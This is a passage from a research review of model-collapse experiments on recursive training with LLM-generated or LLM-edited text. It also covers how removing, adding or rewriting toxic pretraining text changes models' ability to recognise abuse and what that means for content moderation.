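Other differences from the web probably make the experiments overstate the loss. In most of them, a model learned only from its immediate predecessor's output. The web mixes output from many models with new human writing, and old pages often stay online. Eleven generations would also take more than a decade if developers trained one new model a year.

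The models in these experiments mostly continued a short opening or answered a prompt. None edited a person's draft, and few if any had gone through the post-training that makes a chatbot polite. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether repeated editing would cause losses faster or slower than repeated generation.

Guo and colleagues considered a more realistic test but decided it was impossible because they couldn't get a large collection of LLM text that real users had posted online. Shared ChatGPT conversations raised copyright problems, and no detector at the time could reliably find LLM text on the web. LLM-edited pages are still hard to detect.

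## When human text in the mix prevents the loss

In most of the recursive-training experiments, each model learned only from its predecessor's output. If developers instead keep the original human text and add synthetic text to it, a model's average error tends to stop growing. Rare forms could still disappear, though, and few researchers have checked whether they do.

### Replacement and accumulation

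Both designs start with a model trained on human text. That model generates a synthetic dataset the same size as the human one. Under replacement, each later model trains only on the previous model's output. Under accumulation, each new dataset is added to the human text and all earlier synthetic datasets, so the second model's corpus is half synthetic and the tenth model's is 90% synthetic.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two designs on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, pretraining a new model from scratch in every round. Under replacement, the models predicted real text less well each round, and declined faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. Under accumulation, prediction stayed level or improved at both temperatures. Because an accumulating corpus also grows, the team tested a purely synthetic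 corpus that grew at the same rate. Models trained on it still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that the original text matters and not just the amount.

The "real" text in this experiment was TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. It presumably contained almost no slang, swearing or dialect to lose.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also extended an earlier proof about linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. In each round, the fitted model generates new data with fresh noise, and the next model learns from them. If the first model's expected squared error is e, the error after n rounds of replacement is e · n. With accumulation it is

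e · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds e · π²/6, or about 1.64e. The data from round i make up only 1/i of the corpus when they arrive, so their noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

The table gives the error as a multiple of e. The last row is an approximation for comparison and assumes that every round adds new real data.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
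|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Real data plus all synthetic data so far | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| The same amount of data, all real | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit. But the hundredth model is still slightly worse than the first, despite having a hundred times as much data. If all that data were real, its error would be about a hundredth of the first model's.

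### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Whether the third row of that table counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, including a rise in average error, a loss of variance and the disappearance of rare data. In one image-generation experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, use a stricter standard that counts the third row as collapse, because the model's error is much larger than the same amount of natural data would give.

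Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation experiments, argue that the most alarming forecasts depend on replacement, whereas in practice developers don't delete existing web text after training a model. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and filters have improved. They calculate that even under full replacement, sampling noise alone would take trillions of generations to reduce a web-sized corpus to a single repeated item.

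The main critics of the collapse story expect average error to stay under control, but they also expect models to lose some of the tail of real data, including rare language, at a rate that nobody knows. They know of no study that has worked out how this loss depends on whether synthetic text replaces earlier data or is added to it.

### Random noise and steady preferences

In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about mixing. They model the choice of the next token in one fixed context. Every generation trains on the same N real examples plus n synthetic ones from the previous model. They prove that later models stay close to the first if n grows only with the logarithm of N, and conclude that the amount of synthetic data should be "exponentially smaller" than the amount of real data.

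Their condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Suppose the first model gives a token a probability of p. In the same setting, the variance of later models' estimates around p settles at

n · p(1 − p) / (N² + 2Nn + n)

This stays below p(1 − p)/2N however large n becomes. That limit is about half the variance that sampling had already introduced into the first model. If real examples make up a tenth of the training data, sampling noise also can't push a token's probability below a tenth of what it was in the first model. In their own test, with a small model trained on Shakespeare, Seddik and colleagues likewise found that real text kept later models stable.

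This reassurance assumes that the models have no bias, so that sampling noise is the only source of error. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), also from Dohmatob's team, drops that assumption and counts any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data as synthetic. It finds that collapse generally persists, even with unlimited data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Giving synthetic data less weight doesn't solve the problem unless the weight also shrinks to almost nothing.

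Suppose a slang word occurs 10 times per million words in human text and twice per million in synthetic text. A corpus that is a quarter synthetic will contain it 8 times per million, whatever its size. The softening of swear words and the shift towards formal prose are biases of this kind, so the pessimistic result is more relevant to LLM editing.

Accumulation slows a steady bias but doesn't stop it. If each model uses the slang word half as often as its training corpus does, replacement leaves the tenth corpus with 0.2% of the word's original share. Accumulation leaves it with 35%, and the share keeps falling towards zero because the original human uses, though still in the corpus, make up less and less of it. New human text can halt the decline. If half of each new batch comes from people who use the word as often as before, its share never falls below two thirds of the original.

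### A good average can hide a lost tail

Rare forms contribute so little to average error that a model can lose many of them while its scores barely change. Suppose a thousand slang words each occur once per million words, and a model starts giving each one half its proper probability. Its error on each occurrence then rises by one bit. Together the words make up 0.1% of the text, so average error rises by only 0.001 bits per word, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to 20.01.

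Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a visual example in their own accumulation experiments, when they trained image models on 200,000 photographs of faces. After several rounds of accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. They judged this by looking at samples rather than counting. Unlike in the language experiment, the average error also rose slowly, which gave some sign of the loss.

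Including some real data may not be enough to prevent the loss. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models sometimes failed on a rare category of clothing even though most of the training pictures were real. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, adding fresh human text made little difference to how varied the generated stories were.

Riis counted surviving words in text by three authors. Replacing a quarter of Conan Doyle's text in each round, instead of half, raised the share of the vocabulary that survived 12 rounds only from 84% to 86%. The results for Jane Austen and Charles Darwin were similar. But the program discarded the text it replaced, whereas accumulation keeps the original text. None of these language experiments counted rare words under full accumulation.

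Keeping the original human text in an archive doesn't mean a model will train on all of it, because a developer with a fixed budget has to sample from a growing corpus. If a word occurs 100 times in the human text and that text is a tenth of the corpus, a sample the size of the original will contain about ten of those uses. Schaeffer and colleagues say that average error appears to stabilise in this case too, but nobody has proved it. Drayson and colleagues found that, with a fixed sample size, adding synthetic text from older generations made little difference.

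### Filtering out machine text

Drayson and colleagues tried to favour human text in a pool without labels. They trained a detector to estimate the probability q that a text is machine-written, then drew training texts at random with weights proportional to

(1 − q)^b

A larger b penalises suspected machine text more heavily. When b is 1, a text with a q of 0.1 is nine times as likely to be picked in a given draw as one with a q of 0.9. The team let each text appear at most ten times.

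They tested the method over nine generations of recursive training on Wikipedia articles, with two models of 117 million and 360 million parameters. It reduced perplexity by 1.5% to 7.4% in eleven of twelve settings, and by 26% in the twelfth, compared with training on the whole pool. When human and synthetic texts were equally common, it also beat training on the human texts alone, so some of the synthetic text was useful.

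The team did not measure rare words, and the method could make them more or less common. LLMs seldom swear unprompted, so a detector might associate swearing with human authors and select text containing it more often. But it could also select unusual human writing less often. The detector's accuracy was 95% on familiar kinds of text and 86% on text from new domains and an LLM it had not seen.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole collections instead of single texts. It measures the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small models disagree when predicting the text. The score is the collection's distance from a reference sample written before LLMs were common. Because the score doesn't show the direction of the difference, unusually rich vocabulary could raise it as much as unusually poor vocabulary. The team found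 that separate thresholds for naturally repetitive kinds of text, such as legal and clinical documents, kept false alarms close to the intended rate. A forum written in dialect might need its own threshold too.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also lists watermarks as a remedy. A watermark is a hidden signal embedded in text as an LLM generates it. Filters can use a watermark only if the LLM's developer has included one.

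### Learning from many models

Synthetic text on the web comes from many LLMs, and their random errors may partly cancel out. Wu and colleagues represent the models as a network in which each one learns from the output of certain others, with natural data as a source that never changes. For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, they prove that errors stay under control if every model has a direct or indirect path to reliable data. If one model learns only from itself, it collapses, and so does any model that learns from it, even one with its own reliable source.

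The proof assumes that all the models are learning the same distribution, and it covers accumulated sampling error but not a bias that the models share. GPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted van Nuenen's stories in the same direction, so mixing their output would not restore the casual register that each removes. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that models that learn from one another can improve but become more alike.

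### Publication rules

People and automated filters choose which text to publish, and their choices can preserve patterns that the generating model would lose. Riis's second theorem describes when this happens. In an endless text that repeats 0011, for example, 0 and 1 are equally likely to follow any single symbol. A model that uses only the previous symbol therefore produces output that looks like coin tosses, although a model that uses the previous two could predict the text perfectly.

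Riis calls publication "descriptive" if it recycles or imitates the existing corpus without applying a standard of quality. The corpus eventually keeps only the structure that the generating model's short window can capture, and the 0011 pattern is lost to noise. In "normative" publication, the publisher scores text against a standard. If only text with longer patterns can meet that standard, those patterns can last indefinitely.

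The theorem measures the surviving structure as the number of extra bits needed to encode a block of text with the short-window model. If the blocks extend L symbols beyond the window and the alphabet has s symbols, the maximum is

L · log₂ s

Riis tested this with five symbols, a three-symbol window and five-symbol blocks. After 40 rounds, descriptive publication left less than 0.00001 bits of extra structure, while normative publication left 2.57 of a possible 4.64 bits.

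In the normative test, though, 80% of each round's text came from a fixed target outside the loop. That is much like adding fresh human text every round, so it is no surprise that the structure lasted. The target also included only 30 of the 3,125 possible blocks. A publication rule preserves the kind of text it favours, which may not include rare words. When Riis favoured continuations that would keep the Conan Doyle model on familiar three-word sequences, the text became more repetitive.

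Verification works best with a clear test, such as running a program or checking a proof. Riis warns that selecting ordinary prose may reinforce patterns that editors and society already prefer. A publisher that rewards polish will select against slang. Rewarding authentic dialect could help to preserve it, but the publisher would probably need native speakers to judge the text.

### Is human text still a clean reserve?

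Text from before ChatGPT is safe from LLM editing as long as someone keeps the original copy. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading AI laboratories have already collected large amounts of human text from the web. But an archive that ends in 2022 has no later slang and no opinions about later events.

Newer human text is a less dependable reserve. Drayson and colleagues' detector labels text as either human or machine, but a post that a person wrote and an LLM polished fits neither label. Under the definition in *Strong Model Collapse*, such a post counts as synthetic if polishing changes the distribution of its language.

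New human text provides less protection if people edit it with LLMs. In the earlier example, half of each new batch came from people, which kept the slang word above two thirds of its original share. If LLM editing removed a third of the word's uses in that half, the minimum would drop to 44% of the original share. A developer who counted the edited posts as human would still record the mix as half human.

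Recorded conversation may be a better source of new slang and dialect, because people can't ask an LLM to polish their words before they speak. The transcripts would still need to keep the speakers' wording.

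## How well models recognise harmful language they have seldom read

Small language models recognise toxic text less well when they are trained on less of it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that removed toxic text from a corpus or added more. No one appears to have published an experiment that pretrained one model on original abuse and another on an LLM-softened version, then compared how well they recognise abuse.

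Producing harmful text, recognising it and refusing to help with it are different abilities, and a change to the corpus can affect each differently. Developers usually filter toxic text to stop a model from producing it. This practice continues in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes removing "not safe for work" content from the pretraining data.

### The closest experiments on rewritten text

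*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to a direct test. The team pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They trained one model only on safe text. For the others, they added LLM rewrites of harmful pages, along with the refusals and moral lessons from *Safety Pretraining*, either from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to separate safe web pages from unsafe ones.

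The probe worked slightly better when the rewrites came earlier in training. The improvement was larger when the training data also marked unsafe text with a warning token. Training on rewritten harmful text therefore seems to teach a model slightly more about harm than training on no harmful text. But the comparison didn't include a model trained on the original harmful pages, so it can't show what rewriting loses. The rewrites also explained why the material was harmful, which an LLM polishing a forum post would not do.

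Other experiments on rewritten text measured models' preference for stereotypes or their toxic output, rather than how well they recognise harmful language. Trhlik and colleagues found that deleting toxic sentences clearly reduced a small model's preference for stereotypes, but having an LLM rewrite them reduced it surprisingly little, perhaps because the LLM's own biases entered the corpus. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic passages in the training data cut GPT2-XL's toxicity probability, a measure of how readily it produces toxic text, from 0.42 to 0.18. A model could produce less abuse after such training whether it recognises abuse well or badly.

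### Removing toxic pages

The main evidence on filtering comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). The team pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two corpora: C4 without its usual banned-word filter, and the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, code and academic papers. They used Perspective to score each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 and removed every document above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried C4's banned-word filter and an "inverse" filter that removed the least toxic documents.

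They measured identification by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples from three collections of offensive or hateful text and testing it on other examples from the same collections. They measured production by prompting the models and scoring the continuations with Perspective. The table shows the average change compared with a model trained on all of C4.

| Filter | Documents kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic output |
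|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic removed | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Scores above 0.95 removed | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Word list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Stricter filters made the models less toxic and worse at identifying toxicity. The pattern was the same for the Pile, but the strictest filter reduced identification performance by only 2.7%. Only one model seems to have been trained on each version of the data, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

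The losses also varied between test sets. With the strictest filter on C4, the score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the last round of DynaHate, a collection of posts that people wrote to fool a classifier, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. A model with little exposure to abuse may handle typical examples but fail on difficult ones.

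The strictest filter discarded 39% of C4, and Longpre and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on a random 61%. But a smaller corpus is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because a quality filter that discarded 55% of C4 improved identification, and so did the inverse filter.

The quality filter's success is some evidence against the idea that formal text makes models worse at recognising abuse, because the filter favoured text resembling Wikipedia and books. It may have succeeded partly because books contain a lot of profanity and sexual content in well-edited prose. Removing books from the Pile lowered identification by 1.3%. Removing its chat logs, subtitles and similar text made almost no difference, but these were only about 1% of the corpus.

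### Adding toxic pages

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead. They pretrained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. They then trained new copies on the same text plus messages from 4chan's politics board, the source that Jiang and colleagues later cleaned with an LLM. They varied the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs at each proportion.

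The team first tested detection by showing each model four labelled ToxiGen statements and asking it to label others "yes" or "no". Detection improved steadily as the amount of 4chan text increased. ToxiGen focuses on implicit hate, so a list of swear words would not have helped much. Scores on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge hardly changed, ranging from 31.2% to 32.8%.

Li and colleagues then examined Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. They trained a probe on each head to predict whether people had judged a statement toxic. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained only on C4 (p = 0.0002; 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points). The average gain was small, but more heads reached high accuracy. The p-value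 reflects variation among the heads of two models, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the team trained both models again.

Finally, they tried to suppress toxic output by shifting the activations of 30 heads while the models generated text. The table shows the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts.

| Suppression | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
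|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic by default than the clean model, but much easier to correct. Under weak suppression, the two models predicted ordinary web text about equally well. Strong suppression gave the 4chan model a very low toxicity score, but damaged its general predictions more than the clean model's. The benefit peaked when around 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and shrank above that. Preference training also worked better on the 4chan model, reducing its toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model.

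### Entanglement

Li and colleagues explain these results through entanglement, the overlap between the directions that a model uses for different features. A model turns text into a long list of numbers, which marks a point in a space with many dimensions. Features such as toxicity often correspond to directions in that space. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. The entanglement of feature i is its largest overlap with any other feature:

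Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the direction for feature i, scaled to a length of 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. With N features in M dimensions, where N is greater than M, the largest entanglement must be at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

The team tested the idea on a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, for which the limit is √(8/44), or about 0.43. The features were short sequences from three simple random processes, one of which was made rarer in the training data. Features of the common processes had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features of the rare process were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply as the model trained on more examples of them.

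An invented example shows why overlap could matter for moderation. Suppose the toxicity direction overlaps with the direction for casual language by 0.8. A post with toxicity a and casualness b then scores a + 0.8b along the toxicity direction. A friendly, very casual post (a = 0, b = 1) scores 0.8, while a formal insult (a = 0.7, b = 0) scores only 0.7. With an overlap of 0.3, the friendly post would score 0.3, well below the insult's 0.7.

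Nobody has shown that entanglement fell in Olmo-1B. Li and colleagues did not measure it there, because the number of features in a real language model is unknown. The probes may have been more accurate because features overlapped less, or because the model had learned more about abuse.

### Toxic language or just casual language?

Messages from 4chan contain slang and forum talk as well as abuse, but *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that casual language alone does not explain the improved detection. The researchers took a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B, whose developers had filtered its corpus heavily for toxicity, and continued its pretraining for 4 billion tokens. About 5% of this text came from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. They then trained probes to separate toxic from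 harmless comments in a public dataset.

Recognition did not improve when the team included only the harmless sentences from those documents, but it did when they included the toxic sentences too. In shorter runs, recognition kept improving as they raised the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. A model may therefore learn little about abuse from a thread that has lost its abuse, even if the thread keeps its casual tone.

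Wang and colleagues also separated recognition from production. Pretraining normally rewards a model for predicting every token. In their "masked" version, the model could read the toxic tokens, but they did not count towards the training loss:

loss = −Σ log p(token | preceding text), summed over the other tokens only

The model still had to use a toxic remark to predict the harmless reply that followed. It recognised toxicity better than a model trained on the same posts in the normal way, and it produced much less toxic text. A developer can therefore reduce toxic output without removing abuse from the training data.

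### Refusing a topic without understanding it

Filtering doesn't always make a model harder to control. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to find medical text in a corpus of educational web pages, then pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on four versions of the corpus. The first was unfiltered, and the second had no medical documents. In the third, a placeholder replaced each medical token. In the fourth, the medical tokens stayed in the input but did not count towards the loss, as in the masked Reddit experiment.

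The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. One stated that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The team then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer other requests normally, and tested them on new questions:

- **Placeholders:** The model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests.
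- **Visible but not counted:** The model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
- **No medical documents:** The model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Only one of the three filtering methods made refusal easier, but that result shows that a model can learn to refuse a topic it knows almost nothing about. Linear probes also distinguished medical tokens from others nearly as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller in larger models.

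Rathi and Radford argue that this is compatible with the results on toxicity. A model that has never trained on medical words may be able to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, without knowing what a bone cyst is.

Abuse rarely has such a simple cue, because hostile and harmless remarks often contain the same words. A model that treated unfamiliar wording as a sign of harm would miss an attack in ordinary words and might flag a harmless post in a dialect that was rare in its training data.

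Another test by Rathi and Radford supports this distinction. The filtered models did poorly when probes had to separate text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Telling affectionate swearing from abuse is more like this test than like spotting a medical question, because a toxicity filter can remove both kinds of swearing.

### From filtered text to softened text

LLM editing would probably remove less toxic language than the strictest filters. In the earlier example, an LLM paraphrased a third of all posts, and the share containing swearing fell from 3.5% to 2.5%. Removing every C4 document with a toxicity score above 0.5 lowered models' identification of toxic language by only 1.8%. By that rough comparison, one round of editing would lower identification by less, though repeated rounds could lower it by more.

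A filter deletes a hateful page, whereas an LLM that rewrites the page may keep its claims in politer words. The rewritten pages might help a later model recognise polite hatred. The larger risk may be that rewriting removes friendly insults, which could lead later models to misjudge friendly swearing. Overall scores might hardly change even if this happened, and none of the filtering experiments measured these mistakes separately.

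It also matters whether a model needs a certain number of toxic examples or a certain share of them in its training data. The Reddit text that improved recognition in the 4-billion-token runs included about 34 million tokens that the classifier rated definitely toxic. The same amount would be less than a thousandth of one percent of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens. A web-sized corpus should contain plenty of toxic examples even after heavy editing, but if the share matters, as the toy experiment suggests, a bigger corpus won't help. The 4chan and Reddit experiments can't show whether the number or the share matters, because each changed both together.

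### Larger models and labelled examples

Larger models have more room to keep features apart. The geometric lower limit on entanglement is at most 1/√M, where M is the number of dimensions. Li and colleagues give Olmo-1B's width as 1,024 dimensions, so its limit is at most about 0.03. Training may not reach that limit, however. The toy models ended up with an entanglement of 0.8 when their limit was 0.43.

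There is some direct evidence that model size helps. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted short verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" throughout the training text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on these verdicts in both pretraining and post-training detected 91% of unsafe responses. One trained on them only in post-training detected 80%, with slightly fewer false alarms. The difference in overall classification scores shrank but did not disappear as the models grew from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, so larger models seem to learn more from the same labelled examples. However, both versions were trained on the same web pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels can make up for abuse that is missing from the corpus.

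The 2023 filtering results are more relevant to that question because Longpre and colleagues tested identification only after fine-tuning on labelled abuse. The fine-tuning examples came from the same collections as the test examples, which should have made the task easier. The team did not publish scores from before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning nearly closed the gap on ToxiGen or there was little gap to begin with.

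In the same project, a one-year mismatch between the fine-tuning text and the test text lowered scores by an average of 2.8 points across five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers. A one-year mismatch in the pretraining text lowered them by 0.4 points, even when the fine-tuning text came from the right period. If the same pattern holds for abuse, up-to-date labelled examples would matter more than the pretraining corpus but would not fully replace it. The pretraining penalty was close to zero in models with 20 million parameters but larger in those with 1.5 billion, so increasing model size does not reduce every gap of this kind.

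## What narrower training data means for content moderation

Platforms rarely moderate posts with a pretrained model alone. They add labelled examples or a written policy, and people review some of the decisions. These steps can make up for some gaps in the pretraining data, though they can also introduce LLM-written text. No published study appears to have traced a moderation failure to LLM-rewritten pretraining text. The available evidence comes from tests of existing moderation systems and experiments with synthetic training examples.

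### How a moderation system works

Some developers fine-tune a pretrained model on posts that people have labelled abusive or harmless, producing a classifier that scores new posts. Others write the platform's rules in ordinary language and have an LLM apply them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reads a developer's policy and returns a decision with an explanation.

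A platform that uses a score also has to choose thresholds. It might remove posts that score above 0.9, send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest up. Lowering the thresholds catches more abuse but flags more harmless posts.

LLMs are taking over more content moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta had begun testing moderation tools built on them. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a *Financial Times* report that LLMs had already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Meta said people would still review some content. Google's Perspective, an older toxicity scorer, closes on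 31 December 2026, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help with switching to a replacement.

A narrower corpus could weaken such a system at several points. The pretrained model may be worse at interpreting a dialect or a coded insult. If an LLM writes or labels the training examples, the classifier can end up with the same gaps as the LLM. An LLM that applies a written policy still has to interpret the post correctly. Human reviewers can correct mistakes mainly in the posts they receive, and a coded insult that the system scores low may never reach them.

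### What fresh labels can fix

Labelled examples can turn a small model into a strong classifier. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 36 combined English datasets of hate speech and other abuse, about 650,000 examples. It averaged 70.3 out of 100 across 17 tasks. Models each trained on a single dataset averaged 68.0, and GPT5-mini, which worked from prompts alone, averaged 55.3.

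Part of the gap with GPT5-mini probably reflects each dataset's labelling rules, which the fine-tuned model could learn. GPT5-mini did better on a yes-or-no test of hate against women and immigrants, scoring 66.8 to the fine-tuned model's 56.8. The experiment used a single pretraining corpus for its main model, so it can't show whether fine-tuning on labelled examples would make up for pretraining on little abusive text. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models were still worse at identifying toxicity after fine-tuning.

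Another remedy is to resume pretraining on the missing kind of text. Edman and colleagues cite HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on a million posts from banned Reddit communities.

### Training on synthetic abuse

Human labels are expensive and reading abuse all day is unpleasant, so developers have tried using LLMs to write the training examples. The results range from clearly worse than human data to about as good.

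The worst results come from detoxification (rewriting a rude sentence politely), not detection. In *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had LLMs write toxic versions of neutral or negative sentences, trained models to reverse the change, and tested those models on sentences written by people. Models trained on human data scored 0.481 on a joint measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Training on the LLM-written data lowered the score by 0.022 to 0.053 when the LLMs had started from the neutral half of the same human dataset, and by 0.119 to 0.159 when they had started from negative film reviews.

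The paper attributes the losses to a lack of variety. One LLM used a single swear word 15,413 times, whereas the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The human data contained 390 distinct insults, compared with 293 to 386 in the synthetic sets. But variety can't explain the largest losses. The sets based on film reviews averaged more distinct insults than the other synthetic sets (360 against 326) and still produced much worse models. Those models mostly lost points for changing the meaning, which suggests that film reviews were a poor starting point.

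Synthetic examples have improved hate speech detection when developers planned for variety. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight LLMs write about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 varied personas. Six automated judges labelled the results, and the team selected 67,452 examples, half of them hateful. Fine-tuning on these raised the average F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 70.7 to 78.4. The gain was 7 to 8 points on each of four benchmarks, three of which consist of posts by people.

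In another test on recent topics, such as hostility over vaccines and masks, 540 new synthetic examples raised the same model's score from 61.0 to 76.7. But one classifier that already scored 90.8 on a Twitter benchmark fell to 84.6 after training on the PersonaHate data.

Variety mattered even when the amount of data stayed the same. With 2,000 examples from one LLM about one group, a smaller classifier averaged 64.5. It reached 70.8 with examples from eight LLMs, and 72.6 when those examples also covered all 34 groups. (The paper's text gives a smaller rise, from 67.6 to 69.3, but its significance test matches the larger one.)

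*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) compares several ways of filling a gap in real data. The researchers kept half of the labelled posts in four datasets, replaced the rest with other text, and trained two classifiers. In the ToxiGAN method, an LLM supplies only neutral sentences, and a separate generator learns abuse from real posts. The table shows average F1 scores for the hateful categories.

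| Added to half of the real data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Toxic text written by GPT-4.1 | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| Real posts translated into German and back | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| ToxiGAN text | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| The other half of the real data | 46.4 | 48.8 |

ToxiGAN's text was about as useful as the missing human posts, while adding GPT-4.1's text was worse on average than adding none. The team suspects that safety training toned down GPT-4.1's text. That text did raise BERT's score from 68.1 to 71.8 on tweets about race and sex, but it cut the score from 34.6 to 26.0 on a dataset with finer categories.

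Both successful methods used abuse written by real people. ToxiGAN learned from labelled posts, and more than half of PersonaHate's selected personas came from 4chan messages written between 2016 and 2019. The results therefore don't show that developers could do without human examples, and neither method would find a coded insult missing from its sources.

### Overall accuracy and rare kinds of post

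A model can have high overall accuracy, or low average prediction error, and still fail on rare language. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 100,000 posts and replaces its moderation model with one that is worse at interpreting a coded insult and a rare dialect.

| Type of post | Number | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abuse | 4,800 | 4,320 (90%) | 4,320 (90%) |
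| Abuse using the coded insult | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) |
| Harmless posts in the dialect | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 800 (80%) |
| Other harmless posts | 94,000 | 93,060 (99%) | 93,060 (99%) |
| All posts | 100,000 | 98,520 (98.5%) | 98,220 (98.2%) |

Overall accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points. Recall, the share of abusive posts that the system catches, falls from 80% to 20% for the coded insult, but only from 89.6% to 87.2% for all abuse. The system flags ten times as many harmless posts by dialect speakers.

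Current models moderate some kinds of content much better than others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, scored 85.5 overall on one benchmark, but its scores ranged from 63.5 to 92.8 depending on which group was attacked. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 82.8 on anti-Asian hate and 2.5 on rhetoric about the 2021 Capitol riot. These results don't show that gaps in pretraining caused the differences.

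### Harmless posts that look abusive

Automated moderation was biased against dialect before chatbots were widespread. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English (AAE). Another team found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that a widely used model, toxic-bert, scored AAE text as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. With scores like these, applying the same threshold to everyone removes more posts by dialect speakers.

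New human labels can also be biased against African American English (AAE). In Sap's experiments, people were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. In later work by the same group, annotators who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. A platform that tries to make up for missing pretraining text with carelessly collected labels could make its moderation system worse.

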